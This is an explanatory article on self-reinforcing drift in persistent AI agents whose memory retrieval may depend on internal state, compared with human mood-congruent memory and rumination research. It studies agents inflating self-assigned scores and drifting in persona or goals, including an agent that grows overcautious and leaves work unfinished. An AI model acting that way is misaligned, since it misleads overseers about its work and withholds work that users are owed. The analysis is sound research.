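# State-dependent memory retrieval and self-reinforcing drift in persistent AI agents

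## Memory, internal state and the loop between them

A persistent agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that keeps memories from one session or task to the next. Imagine one that looks after a company's databases. On Monday it tries to move customer records into a new table. The job fails, and it writes a note saying that the migration failed, that customers were locked out for an hour, and that it should take more care. On Tuesday it gets a similar job. It retrieves the note, moves a tenth of the records, stops twice to ask for confirmation and runs out of time, so it logs a second failure. The database was working properly on Tuesday, but the agent now has two failure notes to retrieve for its next job.

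Psychologists have long studied a similar loop in people. A low mood can bring unhappy memories to mind, and those memories can keep the mood low. Rumination is their term for repeated, passive dwelling on distress. Whether agents do anything comparable is an empirical question, and each part of the loop needs its own test because any one of them could fail to pass the effect on.

### How an agent keeps memories

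A language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Anything an agent needs from earlier sessions therefore has to reach the model as text from a memory store, which holds the logs, notes, summaries, rules and self-descriptions that the agent keeps outside the weights. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes the whole store from the few records that reach the model at a given moment. Retrieval is the step that selects those few. The records range from raw logs through critiques of a single attempt to general rules that the agent has drawn from many attempts. Monday's note is a mixture, since it reports an event and adds advice.

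*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives three reasons to use retrieval even though some models can now take in one or two million tokens (word fragments) at once: models tend to lose information in the middle of a long text, rereading the entire history at every turn is slow and expensive, and facts go out of date. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon, for example, the system needs a way to handle the old address.

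Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

In the first equation, the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ depends on the input $x_t$ (such as a user's message or a tool's output), the records that the retrieval function $R$ reads from the store $M_t$, and the current goals $g_t$. $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. In the second equation, the next store $M_{t+1}$ depends on the present store, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$, such as a grade. The procedure $U$ writes the new store and may summarise, merge or delete records as well as add them. On Tuesday, $R$ returned Monday's note, $a_t$ was the timid attempt, $o_t$ was the missed deadline, and $M_{t+1}$ contained both notes.

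The store influences the agent's actions, which in turn change the store, so Du calls this a feedback loop and warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps. The grade $r_t$ can make this worse, because it often comes from the agent itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that score their own episodes and store the scores. Storing an agent's own outputs, judgements or summaries as new memories is called write-back. Once a score affects which memories the agent selects or trusts, it works like a reward, even though the weights never change. Our database agent might have scored Tuesday's half-finished job highly for prudence. That high score would then drive the loop, even with no failure in the log.

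### A retrieval score with no mood in it

The equations leave open what $R$ does. One influential answer comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who built a simulated town of 25 characters on the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character kept a running list of everything it observed, and retrieval gave every item on the list a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

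Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10 when it first stores it. For relevance, the system turns the memory and the current query into embeddings (lists of numbers) and computes their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1. All three weights $\alpha$ were 1, so the score is the sum of the rescaled values.

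Suppose the database agent uses this rule on Tuesday and has three memories in its store. The values are invented, and each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer migration failed (24 hours ago) | 0.887 → 0.85 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 2.65 |
| Supplier migration went smoothly (240 hours ago) | 0.300 → 0.00 | 4 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.33 |
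| Sent the weekly disk report (2 hours ago) | 0.990 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

For the failed migration, 0.995 to the power 24 is 0.887, and (0.887 − 0.300) / (0.990 − 0.300) is 0.85. The failed migration ranks well above the successful one, although the successful one is more similar to the current task.

The formula has no term for mood, so it gives no grounds for reading something like anxiety into that result. Importance comes closest, because the model is prompted to rate how "poignant" a memory is. But the rating doesn't capture valence (how positive or negative something is), and the prompt's examples of a 10 are a break-up and a college acceptance. The model also fixes the rating when it writes the memory, so the agent's condition at recall can't change it. A confident agent and a timid one with the same memory store, clock and query would therefore get the same three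 scores.

Most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, according to Sheverev and colleagues. *PsychoAgent* (2026), which proposes a retrieval rule with an emotional term, likewise describes existing systems as relying on similarity, recency, utility or a single importance score.

The agent's state can still affect retrieval through the query. Du notes that the raw input often makes a poor query, so designers have the model reword it or add the current subgoal. Suppose the timid agent asks its store what could go wrong with a migration, where a confident one would ask how to do it. If the similarity of the failure then rises to 0.85 and that of the success falls to 0.60, the same formula gives them scores of 2.85 and 0.88, a gap about 50% larger than before.

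Park and colleagues built a version of this into their characters. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model reads the latest 100 records, writes three questions about them, uses the questions to search its memory, and stores its conclusions as new memories called reflections. After a bad day, many of those 100 records will be about what happened that day.

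The recency term creates a smaller loop that doesn't involve mood. Recency is measured from the last retrieval, so recalling a memory makes it recent again. If the agent retrieves only the failure on Tuesday and sends the same query on Wednesday, the failure scores 2.80 while the smooth migration stays at 1.33. The effect soon stops growing because rescaled recency can't go above 1.

Some agents have no retrieval formula to inspect. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the model lists the names of its memory files and chooses which to open. Anything in its context could in principle affect that choice.

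### What counts as the agent's state

Here, an agent's internal state is anything about its present condition that can influence retrieval or action. Retrieval is called state-dependent when the state, $s_t$, influences it, so that $R(M_t, x_t)$ becomes $R(M_t, x_t, s_t)$. Three quite different things can serve as $s_t$.

The simplest form of internal state is an explicit mood variable. *Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders on social performance* gives each simulated agent a mood between −1 and 1 and biases recall toward memories whose emotion is close to that mood. A programmer can read this number, plot it or reset it to zero.

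Instead of such a number, most language-model agents have text in their context, including a persona description, a list of goals and the tone of the last twenty messages. People can read this too, but they can't tell from it how strongly a given sentence will affect the next decision.

Finally, there are patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, and push the model towards that trait by adding the direction (a "steering vector"). Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that stored text can have much the same effect. They gave eight models memories that expressed traits such as impatience or thrift, then had them call software tools in situations where those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse settings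 at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, against 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The biased memories also pushed activations in the same direction as an outright instruction would have. This is good evidence that retrieved text changes behaviour, but it doesn't show a loop, because the researchers supplied the biased memories.

The three kinds also differ in how long they last. Activations ordinarily vanish when a session ends, and so does the text in the context unless something saves it. If an agent's timidity on Tuesday makes it timid on Wednesday, with the same weights and the same sort of job, then either the program saved a mood variable or a stored record made the agent timid again.

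### Two ways for mood to match memory

Psychologists distinguish two effects that are easy to confuse. Mood-congruent memory is better memory for material whose emotional tone matches the present mood, whatever the mood was when the person learned it. Mood-dependent memory is better memory when the mood at recall matches the mood at learning, whatever the tone of the material. De Assis da Silva, Tancini and colleagues (2021), in *Autobiographical Memory and Episodic Specificity Across Different Affective States in Bipolar Disorder*, illustrate congruence with a depressed person who tends to remember the bad parts of the past, and dependence with a person who, on becoming manic again, better remembers what happened during the last mania. (Their own study of 74 patients found neither effect.)

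A 1994 experiment by Eich, Macaulay and Ryan, which Wisniewski describes in the encyclopedia entry *Mood Congruent Recall*, shows the difference between state-dependent retrieval and mood congruence. Students in a happy or sad mood described happy, sad and neutral events from their lives. Later they tried to recall those events in the same mood or the opposite one. Students in the same mood recalled more events of all three kinds. Mood congruence alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't help a sad student recall happy or neutral events.

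Definitions of mood congruence vary slightly. Wisniewski ties it to the mood at learning, while Faul and LaBar (2023), in *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, allow a past or a current mood. The current mood matters for an agent's loop because it is the state that could steer retrieval. Eich, Geraerts and colleagues (2008) stress in *Memory in and about Affect* that the human effect is reliable in some conditions and weak or absent in others.

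If the database agent were in a timid state, congruent retrieval would return failures, including ones it logged on confident days. Dependent retrieval would return whatever it wrote while timid, including the disk report. Congruent retrieval seems to me the more direct route to a self-reinforcing loop, because the content of the records it returns all matches the agent's current state. Dependent retrieval would contribute to the loop only to the extent that records from timid days are themselves timid, perhaps in their wording or in the half-measures they describe.

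### When drift feeds itself

The full loop has four links. The agent's state affects what it recalls, what it recalls affects how it behaves, its behaviour creates new memories, and those memories affect its state. Evidence for one link does little to establish the others.

Drift is gradual change away from a starting point. It can be persona drift, a change in the agent's character, manner or self-description, or goal drift, in which the agent's actions depart from the objective it was given. For drift to be self-reinforcing, a shift in state must bring back memories that push the state further in the same direction. That push must come from the memories, so that removing or replacing them would stop it. The loop gain, which is how much of the original shift survives each pass, must also be high enough for the change to grow instead of fading.

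Much drift does not meet these conditions. An agent's behaviour may vary at random, with a timid day followed by a bold one about as often as by another timid one. Its memories may also decay. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a preference for mildly spicy food that repeated summarising turns into a love of very spicy food. In their analysis, each rewrite adds at most a small error $\epsilon$, so the total after $T$ rewrites is at most $T\epsilon$. This limit grows at a steady rate, whereas in a self-reinforcing loop the size of the next step depends on how far the agent has already moved.

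The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent changed because its circumstances did. If the database became unreliable on Monday, caution on Tuesday was sensible. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes change that feedback from the world keeps in check from change that comes from feedback the agent has selected for itself. This distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to the timid agent's log of a missed deadline, which is both kinds of feedback because the deadline really passed and the agent missed it through its own caution. Lam and colleagues list distinguishing drift from a legitimate update as an open problem.

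An experiment can show more than a log. Researchers can run two copies of the agent on the same series of tasks, with memory stores that differ by one note. If the copies' behaviour keeps diverging, but stops diverging when both receive the same retrieved records, the difference is reinforcing itself through memory. A constant gap shows only that the note had a lasting effect.

Tallam's own experiment shows why that last distinction is needed. An agent with a careful self-description scored 2.0 on a scale of decisive, caveat-free behaviour. Rewriting the description to favour speed raised the score to 7.0. The agent then accumulated memories under the new description, and when Tallam restored the old one, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The memories carried the change forward but didn't amplify it on this measure, since the agent scored 7.0 under the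 new description both with and without them. The test used five tasks and one family of models.

Deleting the faulty memory may not solve the problem either. If someone erases Monday's advice to take more care, the agent can draw the same lesson again from Tuesday's log of a cautious, unfinished migration. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and distinguish it from reuse of a faulty record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this idea, but a rule can recur for weeks without getting stronger, and they don't regard amplification as inevitable.

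## How far mood steers what people remember

The loop starts with the effect of state on recall, which psychologists have looked for in people since the 1970s. Mood congruence has held up fairly well, though the effect is probably small and depends on the task. Some laboratories have found mood dependence and others have not, and some of the most damaging evidence against it came from Gordon Bower, the Stanford psychologist whose theory had predicted it.

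### Emotions as nodes in a network

Bower set out the theory in *Mood and memory* (1981), which describes memory as a network that links related nodes. Each node represents a concept, a remembered event or an emotion. When one node is activated, some of the activation spreads to the nodes linked to it, and a memory comes to mind when enough activation reaches it. In this theory, an emotion felt during an event becomes linked to that event, so feeling the same emotion later makes the event easier to recall.

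Both mood effects follow from this, and a simplified equation (not Bower's own) shows how:

$$A_i = q_i + m\,(c_i + e_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation that reaches memory $i$, $q_i$ is the part that comes from the question the person is trying to answer, and $m$ is the strength of the present mood. The mood acts through two links. Mood congruence depends on $c_i$, which reflects the memory's content, and mood dependence on $e_i$, which reflects the mood the person was in when the memory formed.

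Suppose a sad participant ($m = 1$) tries to recall a list that included "grief" and "picnic", both learned in a neutral mood. The request to recall the list gives each word 0.5. "Grief" has a content link to sadness of 0.3, so it reaches 0.8, while "picnic" stays at 0.5. If the participant had been sad while learning "picnic", an $e_i$ of 0.3 would raise it to 0.8 as well. But if the experimenter shows the word "picnic" and asks whether it was on the list, $q_i$ might rise to 2, and the mood would hardly matter.

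Activation can also travel from an event to an emotion. Recalling a funeral activates the sadness node, which passes activation on to other sad memories, so the network contains a feedback loop. Researchers rely on the first half of that loop when they make people sad by asking them to think of something sad. In *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval* (Bower and Mayer, 1985), hypnotised students who recalled a happy or sad event from their lives typically reported the emotion within about a minute. But these students had scored well on a test of hypnotic susceptibility and the experimenter had asked them to feel the emotion, so a stray unhappy memory on an ordinary day probably has a weaker effect.

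A loop can also form without emotion nodes. Eich and colleagues describe an alternative from Wyer and Srull, in which recently used concepts go back on top of a mental "storage bin", where the next search finds them first. This can favour gloomy material simply because the person has just used it. The recency term in the retrieval score of *Generative Agents* works in much the same way.

### The hypnosis experiments

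Much of Bower's early evidence came from hypnosis. Bower, Gilligan and Monteiro (1981), in *Selectivity of learning caused by affective states*, used posthypnotic suggestions to make 16 highly hypnotisable undergraduates happy or sad while they read a story. The readers identified with the character whose mood matched their own, and they recalled more facts about that character. In *Mood and memory*, people recalled a larger share of experiences from their diaries and their childhoods when the tone of those experiences matched their mood at recall. Mood also affected their free associations, fantasies and snap judgements of other people.

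Diaries and childhood memories are poor material for telling mood congruence from mood dependence. Sad events usually make people sad when they happen, so either effect could explain why a sad person later recalls one. Word lists can separate the two effects because an experimenter can have a sad person learn cheerful words.

Bower, Monteiro and Gilligan reported three word-list experiments in 1978. In the first two, each participant learned a single list while happy or sad and later recalled it in the same mood or the opposite one. The mood at recall made no difference. In the third, each participant learned one list while happy and another while sad. The researchers reasoned that the two lists would interfere with each other and that mood could help participants tell them apart. Participants recalled 70% of the words when their moods at learning and recall matched, and 46% when they didn't.

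A gap of 24 percentage points is large for a memory experiment, and several other groups soon reported mood dependence too. But Anne Ellis found none in a 1983 thesis that used funny and sad film clips to change people's moods, and Betty Bayer found none using hypnosis. Isen, Shalker, Clark and Karp had also found none in an earlier experiment with one list. The title of their 1978 paper raised the possibility that mood, memory and behaviour form "a cognitive loop".

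### Bower's failed replication

These doubts led Bower and John Mayer to repeat the two-list experiment with 48 students. Each list had eight pleasant and eight unpleasant nouns, nearly all abstract. The experimenter hypnotised each student, brought on the first mood, and read the first list aloud twice before a recall test and once more before a second test. After removing the first mood, the experimenter brought on the next and taught the second list in the same way. The students then came out of hypnosis and spent about ten minutes on dull tasks such as crossing out letters. They went back under hypnosis, entered a third mood and recalled both lists. Whenever a mood recurred, the student used a different life event to produce it, so that the event couldn't serve as a reminder of the words.

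The percentages below are group averages of each student's final recall as a share of the words that student had recalled at the end of learning.

| Mood at final recall | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Same mood for both lists and recall | 40% | 71% |
| Matched the first list, opposite to the second | 49% | 58% |
| Opposite to the first list, matched the second | 53% | 67% |

On the first list, students in the opposite mood did slightly better than students in the matching one. On the second, students in the matching mood did better, as Bower's theory predicts. Averaged over the two lists, the students whose moods had changed recalled about 58% of the words from the matching list and 56% from the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The printed averages and standard deviations are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 8 points to an advantage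 of about 12, which allows for a modest effect but rules out one of 24 points.

Weak moods are unlikely to explain the failure. The students rated the intensity of their moods at around 6 on a ten-point scale, where 6 or 7 meant very intense. Those whose moods had changed also rated how similar their mood during recall was to each of their learning moods. On a seven-point scale, they gave 5.0 to the matching mood and 2.0 to the other. Bower and Mayer did find mood dependence with one complicated measure, which counted words recalled under the wrong list and words from neither list as well as correct answers. But they had tried several measures, and they called this one suspect.

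Bower and Mayer also looked for faults in the 1978 result. Half of its participants were mental health professionals in a long-running hypnosis workshop led by Gilligan, who may have felt their moods more intensely or gone along with what they thought Gilligan wanted. Bower and Mayer couldn't check the original records for coding errors because Gilligan's data sheets were thrown out when he left Stanford in 1982. Hypnotic skill also couldn't explain the other groups' successes. They concluded that mood-dependent retrieval was "an evanescent will-o'-the-wisp".

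They saw that their result also counted against theories other than Bower's, because mood dependence is predicted by any theory in which an internal state becomes associated with what happens at the time and later helps people recall it. In the simplified equation, their result suggests that $e_i$ is close to zero for word lists. It doesn't suggest the same for $c_i$, because "grief" is linked to sadness by its meaning, whatever the learner felt when studying the word.

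Across the experiments published between 1975 and 1985, mood dependence was strongest in the studies with the smallest samples. This may reflect publication bias, since small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. But the effect was also stronger when people recalled events from their own lives and when researchers compared happiness with sadness instead of with a neutral mood, which is roughly what we would expect if the effect were real but limited.

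### Where congruence holds up

Bower and Mayer's failed replication did show a clear congruence effect. Happy students learned the pleasant words better, and sad students the unpleasant ones. Chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than one time in ten thousand. The experimenters weren't expecting or looking for the effect, so they are unlikely to have prompted the students to show it.

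But this effect came from mood during learning. When Bower and Mayer tested mood during recall in the 32 students whose moods had changed, they found no sign that sad students retrieved more of the unpleasant words they had already learned. In an agent, a bias at learning would affect which experiences it stores and how it describes them, while a bias at recall would affect which stored records it retrieves. Researchers often call both effects mood congruence, so a general statement that mood congruence is well established is weaker evidence that state affects recall than it seems.

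Revelle and Loftus, in *The Implications of Arousal Effects for the Study of Affect and Memory*, cite reviews by Blaney (1986) and by Singer and Salovey (1988) and conclude that mood congruence has held up fairly well in further study but mood dependence has not. Some of the failures to find congruence came from studies of people in their ordinary moods. Hasher and colleagues, for example, found no congruent learning in moderately depressed college students. Mayer and Bower (1985), in *Naturally occurring mood and learning*, accepted that result but suggested that congruent learning might still be "a general though small effect" in such students.

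*Mood-congruent recall and natural mood*, a later paper by Mayer and McCormick, supports the earlier results. It found mood congruence in three studies with 614 people in everyday moods. This matters because the earlier results had other possible explanations. Depressed patients differ from healthy people in many ways besides mood, and people in a laboratory may guess what the mood procedure is for.

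People in a depressed mood are reliably found to be especially likely to recall depressive information when they try to remember it, according to *A meta-analytic review of mood-congruent implicit memory in depressed mood* (2014). Results had been much less consistent for implicit memory, in which past experience affects performance on a task without deliberate effort to remember. When the review combined 20 such studies, depressed groups favoured negative information there too. Depression also goes with poorer memory for events in general, a deficit that James, Weiss-Cowie and colleagues measured across 205 studies in *Depression and Episodic Memory Across the Adult Lifespan*. A low score for happy words can therefore reflect a weaker memory as well as a biased one, so a fair test has to compare happy words with sad and neutral ones in the same people.

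Faul and LaBar's systematic review avoids that problem by covering only studies in which researchers changed the mood of healthy people. Congruence often appeared as more accurate memory for learned material that fitted the mood, or as a preference for recalling events from their own lives that fitted it. It could also appear as false memories of items that fitted the mood but that people had never been shown. False memories would make a loop harder to stop, because gloomy material would no longer be limited to real events. Faul and LaBar also discuss the opposite pattern, in which people repair a mood by recalling material that clashes with it.

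Mood congruence is more reliable in some tasks than in others. Eich and colleagues report stronger effects with complex, realistic material and with open-ended tasks, such as forming an impression of someone or drawing inferences, than with tasks that require little constructive thinking. Other researchers have blamed failures to find the effect on weak moods, tasks that kept people from relating the material to themselves, and people seeing no connection between their mood and the task. If the pattern carries over to agents, an agent's state could influence recall more when it writes a plan from scattered notes than when it looks up a customer's address.

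### When mood affects judgement without memory

People can also make a mood-congruent judgement without recalling any mood-congruent memories. In Schwarz and Clore's affect-as-information model, a person who has to judge something quickly asks how they feel about it and mistakes their existing mood for a reaction to it. Forgas and Moylan gave an attitude survey to people leaving a cinema, and those who had just seen a happy film gave much more positive answers than those who had seen a sad one. Eich and colleagues think the respondents had too little time or motivation to search their memories and probably consulted their mood instead.

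An agent could behave like the filmgoers. If a despondent tone in its context makes it turn down a task, the tone may have affected the decision directly, in which case deleting the agent's unhappiest memories wouldn't help. Researchers can't infer biased retrieval from a change in behaviour unless they also record what the agent retrieved.

Low mood can also improve memory. Forgas, Vargas and Laham (2005) showed people pictures of a car crash and a wedding party, put them in a happy, neutral or sad mood an hour later, and then gave some of them a questionnaire containing false details. The false details caused errors on a later memory test, but a happy mood made these errors more common and a sad mood nearly eliminated them. Eich and colleagues attribute this to the more careful thinking that tends to come with low mood. Sadness can therefore bias people towards sad memories while making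 false information less likely to distort what they remember. A software agent with a "sad" setting would resist false information in this way only if its design also made it check its sources.

### Mood after the event

A mood that people feel only between learning something and recalling it can still affect the memory. In *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events*, people saw emotional material, and then a procedure made them happy or sad. At least a day later, they took recall and recognition tests. They remembered the material's emotional tone as closer to the mood they had been in afterwards, and they were better at recognising items that matched that mood. The strength of the effect depended on how arousing and personally relevant they had found the material when they first saw it. Faul (2023) likewise reports in *Examining Multiple Routes to Emotional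 Memory Bias* that mood after learning strengthened matching content in long-term memory.

The usual explanation is consolidation, in which a fragile new memory becomes stable over hours and days. If mood acts during that time, a bad evening could make the memory of a good morning more negative. An agent's log doesn't consolidate by itself, but many agents rewrite their logs into summaries at the end of a session, and an agent's state at that point could affect the summary in a similar way.

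### When mood dependence appears

Eric Eich, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, treated the conflicting results on mood dependence as a sign that the effect needs particular conditions. In *Searching for Mood Dependent Memory* (1995), he concentrated on four factors:

- whether people produce the material themselves, by imagining or reasoning, or receive it from outside
- whether the memory test is explicit or implicit
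- whether the moods are strong, stable and authentic
- whether the change of mood involves arousal (how stirred up or calm a person is) as well as pleasantness

The best evidence concerns the first factor. *Mood dependent memory for events of the personal past* (1994) reports three experiments in which people in a pleasant or an unpleasant mood described events from their own lives, each prompted by a neutral noun. In all three, people recalled more of those events two or three days later if they were in the same mood as when they described them. The researchers' explanation, which they call the "do-it-yourself" principle, is that mood dependence is more likely when people have to generate both the events and the cues for retrieving them, rather than hear words that someone else reads out.

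In the simplified equation, this principle means that mood matters most when $q_i$ is small. That also fits the difference between free recall, in which people get no hints, and recognition, in which they see the word again. Recognition tests have repeatedly failed to show mood dependence. In Bower and Mayer's experiment, recognition of the first list was worse in the matching mood than in the opposite one. An agent that searches its memory store with a detailed description of the task has a strong outside cue, so by analogy its state should matter less. The characters in *Generative Agents* that write their own questions before searching are closer to people in a free-recall test.

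Arousal may account for some of the conflicting results. Revelle and Loftus note that researchers have used hypnosis, lively music and lists of emotional statements to create what they all call a happy mood. Lively music probably leaves people more aroused than hypnosis, which involves deep relaxation. Arousal can itself act as a retrieval cue, and Clark, Milberg and Ross found state-dependent recall after raising it with exercise and with films. Revelle and Loftus also argue that arousal reduces recall soon after learning but improves retention over longer periods. Some experiments tested memory at once and others waited as long as four days, so the same mood could have helped recall in one study and hurt it in another.

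This explanation is plausible but hard to check in the old data, because few researchers measured arousal and some didn't report the delay. It suggests that a single number for valence may be a poor stand-in for human mood. An agent with one mood score from −1 to 1 can't represent the difference between calm sadness and agitated sadness.

Brain research gives a reason to expect some kind of state dependence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State-dependent memory mechanisms insights from neural circuits and clinical implications*, review evidence that recall works better when brain activity resembles the activity during learning. Internal states change the chemical signals in the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex, three regions involved in memory, so returning to a state could help recreate the earlier pattern. In mice, for example, lithium produces a form of state-dependent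 memory that involves hippocampal receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

The review treats the benefit of matching moods as more settled than experiments on people justify. It also lists that benefit under "mood congruence", although most memory researchers use "mood dependence" for a match between the state at learning and the state at recall. Many of the mechanisms it describes come from research on drugs, stress and fear, often in rodents, and those interventions are much stronger than playing someone sad music. Even drug effects of this kind weaken over long delays. Some states also affect recall in ways other than matching. Acute stress just before a test typically impairs recall, so a stressed person may simply remember less.

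### Real and simulated moods

Language-model agents raise the question of whether a mood has to be real to affect memory. Eich and Macaulay studied this question in people in *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?* (2000). They asked university students to act happy or sad while describing positive, neutral and negative events from their own lives. Two days later, the students tried to recall the gist of all those events while acting out either the same mood or the other one.

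Eich and Macaulay compared the results with those of an earlier study that had induced moods that felt real to the students. Simulated moods produced congruence effects, but these were qualitatively different from those of real moods, and only real moods produced mood dependence.

The comparison is also relevant to the suspicion that participants in Gilligan's hypnosis workshop were playing along. If playing along produced mood dependence, students who were openly acting should have shown it too. They did not, which suggests that the effect in Eich's experiments was more than compliance. The evidence would be stronger if a single experiment had randomly assigned students to real or simulated moods, since two separate studies can differ in other ways.

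An agent whose prompt describes it as despondent is like the acting students in that it has a description of a mood and knows a lot about how people in that mood behave. A student playing sad might pick out unhappy events because a sad person would, and a language model that chooses its own memory files could do the same, producing mood congruence without a real mood. If agents follow the human pattern, a mood that exists only as a description shouldn't bring back neutral records just because the agent wrote them under the same description. But a designer could easily create this mood dependence, which has been hard to reproduce in people, by storing a mood label with each record and ranking records higher when their label matches the current one.

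## How recall becomes rumination, and what interrupts it

Mood-biased recall becomes a spiral only if remembering also changes how the person feels. If sadness leads someone to remember a funeral but the memory makes them no sadder, mood has affected recall without starting a loop.

Isen, Shalker, Clark and Karp proposed such a "cognitive loop" in 1978. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) notes that earlier experiments on mood had mostly tested whether it makes people more helpful. Isen's group suggested that mood makes some material in memory easier to reach. A good mood brings pleasant thoughts to mind, which influence what the person does next and help the mood last.

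In the 1980s the British psychologist John Teasdale applied similar reasoning to depression, and added that people differ in what a low mood reactivates. One person has a gloomy afternoon, while another feels as worthless as they did during an earlier depression. The two might think alike until their mood drops. An agent's memory store could matter in the same way, since a query made in a low state can't return many failures if the store holds few.

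*Thinking About Rumination* (Lyubomirsky, Layous and colleagues, 2015) describes psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's response styles theory, in which rumination is one way of responding to distress. The person keeps thinking about what the bad feelings mean, where they came from and what they will lead to, without acting on the circumstances behind them. According to the theory, rumination prolongs low mood by strengthening negative thinking that matches the mood, interfering with problem solving and driving away other people's support. The last two effects needn't involve biased memory, so evidence that rumination prolongs low mood isn't necessarily evidence for a memory loop.

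### Eight minutes of dwelling

Nolen-Hoeksema and her student Jannay Morrow devised what became the standard experiment. For eight minutes, one group works through prompts such as "think about what your feelings might mean". According to *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination*, the original version had 45 prompts, all worded to be emotionally neutral. The other group pictures things unrelated to themselves, such as a boat slowly crossing the Atlantic. Researchers randomly assign the tasks to both people in ordinary moods and dysphoric people, who have raised symptoms of depression but not necessarily a diagnosis.

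*Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008), a review of these experiments, reports that the choice between rumination and distraction tasks affects only people who already feel low. Compared with distraction, rumination worsened their mood, brought back more negative memories from their own lives and made them worse at solving social problems. Since the prompts contain nothing sad, the negative material must have come from the participants.

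An induced low mood can have similar effects. Morrow and Nolen-Hoeksema made people sad and then assigned them to ruminate or distract themselves. The ruminators stayed sad, while the distracted group ended up less depressed than they had been before the experiment.

Many of these experiments compared only rumination and distraction, so distraction may have lifted mood without rumination doing any harm. Watkins notes that adding a group with no task wouldn't settle the matter, because dysphoric people may ruminate when left alone. But some experiments on worry included a group without instructions, and worrying still increased depressed mood, which suggests that dwelling on problems itself does some harm.

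A bigger difficulty for the memory loop is that the researchers manipulated how people thought, and recall changed too. Eight minutes of focusing on their own tiredness might have lowered people's mood directly, with the extra sad memories as a by-product. Lyubomirsky and colleagues conclude that rumination prompts negative thoughts, which then reinforce the negative mood, but the experiments support the first claim better than the second.

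### Rumination before depression

Studies that follow people over time can show whether rumination comes before depression. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow had measured students' moods and ruminative habits two weeks before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Students who had been more depressed and more inclined to ruminate were more likely to report depressive symptoms ten days and seven weeks after it. In a later study, people kept a diary for 30 days. The more they ruminated in response to a low mood, the longer it lasted, even after the researchers adjusted for how bad it was at the start. Watkins also describes a study in which a watch beeped at random times. People who were ruminating at one beep felt worse at the next, about an hour and a half later, even after adjustment for their mood at the first.

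The evidence is less clear for clinical depression. In *Rethinking Rumination*, Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky (2008) concluded that rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration, which fits poorly with a theory of how low mood sustains itself. They suggested that severely depressed people may all ruminate so much that differences between them predict little, or that other processes take over once an episode has begun. *Psychosocial Vulnerabilities to Depression after Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2012), a study of heart patients, fits the theory better. It found that brooding, the moody and self-critical form of rumination, predicted depression three months later only in patients who were already depressed.

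Depression also predicts later rumination. The review *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress* describes a four-year study by Whisman and colleagues in which each predicted the other. A loop would produce this pattern, but so might a third factor that raises both. Watkins points out that many of the studies didn't account for earlier episodes of depression, which could leave people prone both to ruminate and to become depressed again. The review also includes a study in which rumination didn't predict symptoms a year later once the analysis controlled for mindfulness.

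Some researchers doubt that rumination is a separate cause of depression. *Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression* (2023) treats brooding as a symptom, partly because questionnaires about rumination overlap with those about depression. On that view, brooding would predict depression roughly as a cough predicts a chest infection. But Wilkinson, Croudace and Goodyer (2013), in *Rumination, anxiety, depressive symptoms and subsequent depression in adolescents*, pooled items from three questionnaires given to 658 adolescents at raised risk of mental illness and identified a rumination factor. When other researchers removed the overlapping items from the main rumination questionnaire, brooding still predicted depression a year later. Reflective pondering, in which people analyse their feelings to solve a problem, was associated with more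 depression at the time but less a year later.

### Practising a biased memory

Retrieving a memory tends to make it easier to retrieve again, so if low mood makes someone retrieve unhappy memories, those memories could remain easier to reach even after the mood has passed. The closest human test of this idea is *Practicing Emotionally Biased Retrieval Affects Mood* (Vrijsen, Hertel and Becker, 2016).

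In one experiment, 93 Dutch students learned 40 Swahili words, half with negative meanings such as "guilt" and half with positive ones such as "laughter". All of them studied the whole list three times. After each round, a third of them tried to type the Dutch translations of the negative words, another third did the same for the positive words, and the rest had no practice. After a short unrelated task, the students took a test on half the list.

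| Practice | Negative words recalled | Positive words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| None | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Positive words | 56.1% | 69.7% |

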